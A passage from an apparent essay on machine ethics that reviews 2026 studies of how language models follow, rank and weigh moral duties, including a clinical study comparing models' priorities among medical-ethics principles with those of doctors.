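Across nine models and about 105,000 answers, the score was 0.30. Guessing would give 0.50, and every model scored below that. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and 40 examples helped no more than 5. Fidelity was among the values the models followed least. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the score to 0.25, and telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 0.33.

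These scores do not show that the models misunderstood the duties. The examples fit a preference for the value and a preference for the style equally well, and some users might care most about style. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models which value each option represented, the models matched values to options accurately. People also did well at that task, but they never took the main test, so it is unclear how often they would have followed the value. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

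The same ambiguity arises in GenEth whenever two features distinguish its training cases equally well. But GenEth can't learn a preference for formal language in place of a duty, because it uses only features that an ethicist has entered. A language model that learns directly from examples isn't limited in this way, so it could learn such a preference.

### Models that weigh duties

A more recent study, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), uses a language model to extract dilemmas from four classic books and write each one as a situation and two duties in formal logic. A separate program then checks that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, as in the case of Mary's two promises. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. Passing shows that the duties conflict as the model wrote them, but not whether the model read the book correctly or which duty is weightier. The study's title describes models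 trained to argue about such dilemmas as "decisive but pliable".

The wording of a question can also change the verdict. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models cases in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. When asked whether it is right to report the crime, every model had a median yes rate above 90%, and the relationship made little difference. When asked whether people do report it, the models said yes much less often, and the rate fell sharply as the relationship became closer. Their answers about what they would do themselves followed their judgements of what is right. A designer looking for verdicts would presumably ask what is right, and so get answers that give little weight to personal ties, which Ross considered a basis of duty.

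Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' choices fit any ranking. Five models judged which of two moral violations was worse, across seven kinds of violation, including physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness. Each model completed 12 sets of comparisons. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely choice in every pair. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability in each pair.

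Swapping the order of the two options changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad. Averaging each model's answers hid this instability by making four of the five models appear to have a stable ranking, though it matched none of their individual sets. Wasson and colleagues measured the probabilities of each model's first word, before it could reason, so models that think before answering may be more consistent.

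The models in a clinical study did write out their advice, and they were much steadier. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable options. Each option scores +1, 0 or −1 on each of the four principles of medical ethics, depending on whether it promotes, doesn't affect or violates that principle. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 doctors answered it once. The researchers used these choices to estimate a weight for each principle, with a weighted sum of the differences between the two options' scores predicting how likely someone was to choose each option.

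Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range that covered nearly all the individual doctors. The other four gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. A hospital that used one of those four to supply verdicts would get a rule that overrides patients' wishes much more readily than its doctors would.

Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas. The doctors disagreed far more, and in 24 dilemmas neither option had more than 70% support among them. The models' answers were no less consistent in the dilemmas that divided the doctors most. A designer applying the Andersons' restriction therefore can't find the contested cases by asking one model repeatedly and looking for variation.

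The study also tested the scores. A language model drafted the cases and their scores, and the doctors who reviewed them changed the scores in 36% of the final 50 cases. When eight other doctors scored the options from scratch, pairs of them agreed on 59% of the scores on average. They usually disagreed about whether a principle was involved at all, and seldom about whether an option promoted or violated it. When Chandak and colleagues recalculated the weights from the new scores and the same model choices, the ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two of the 12 models.
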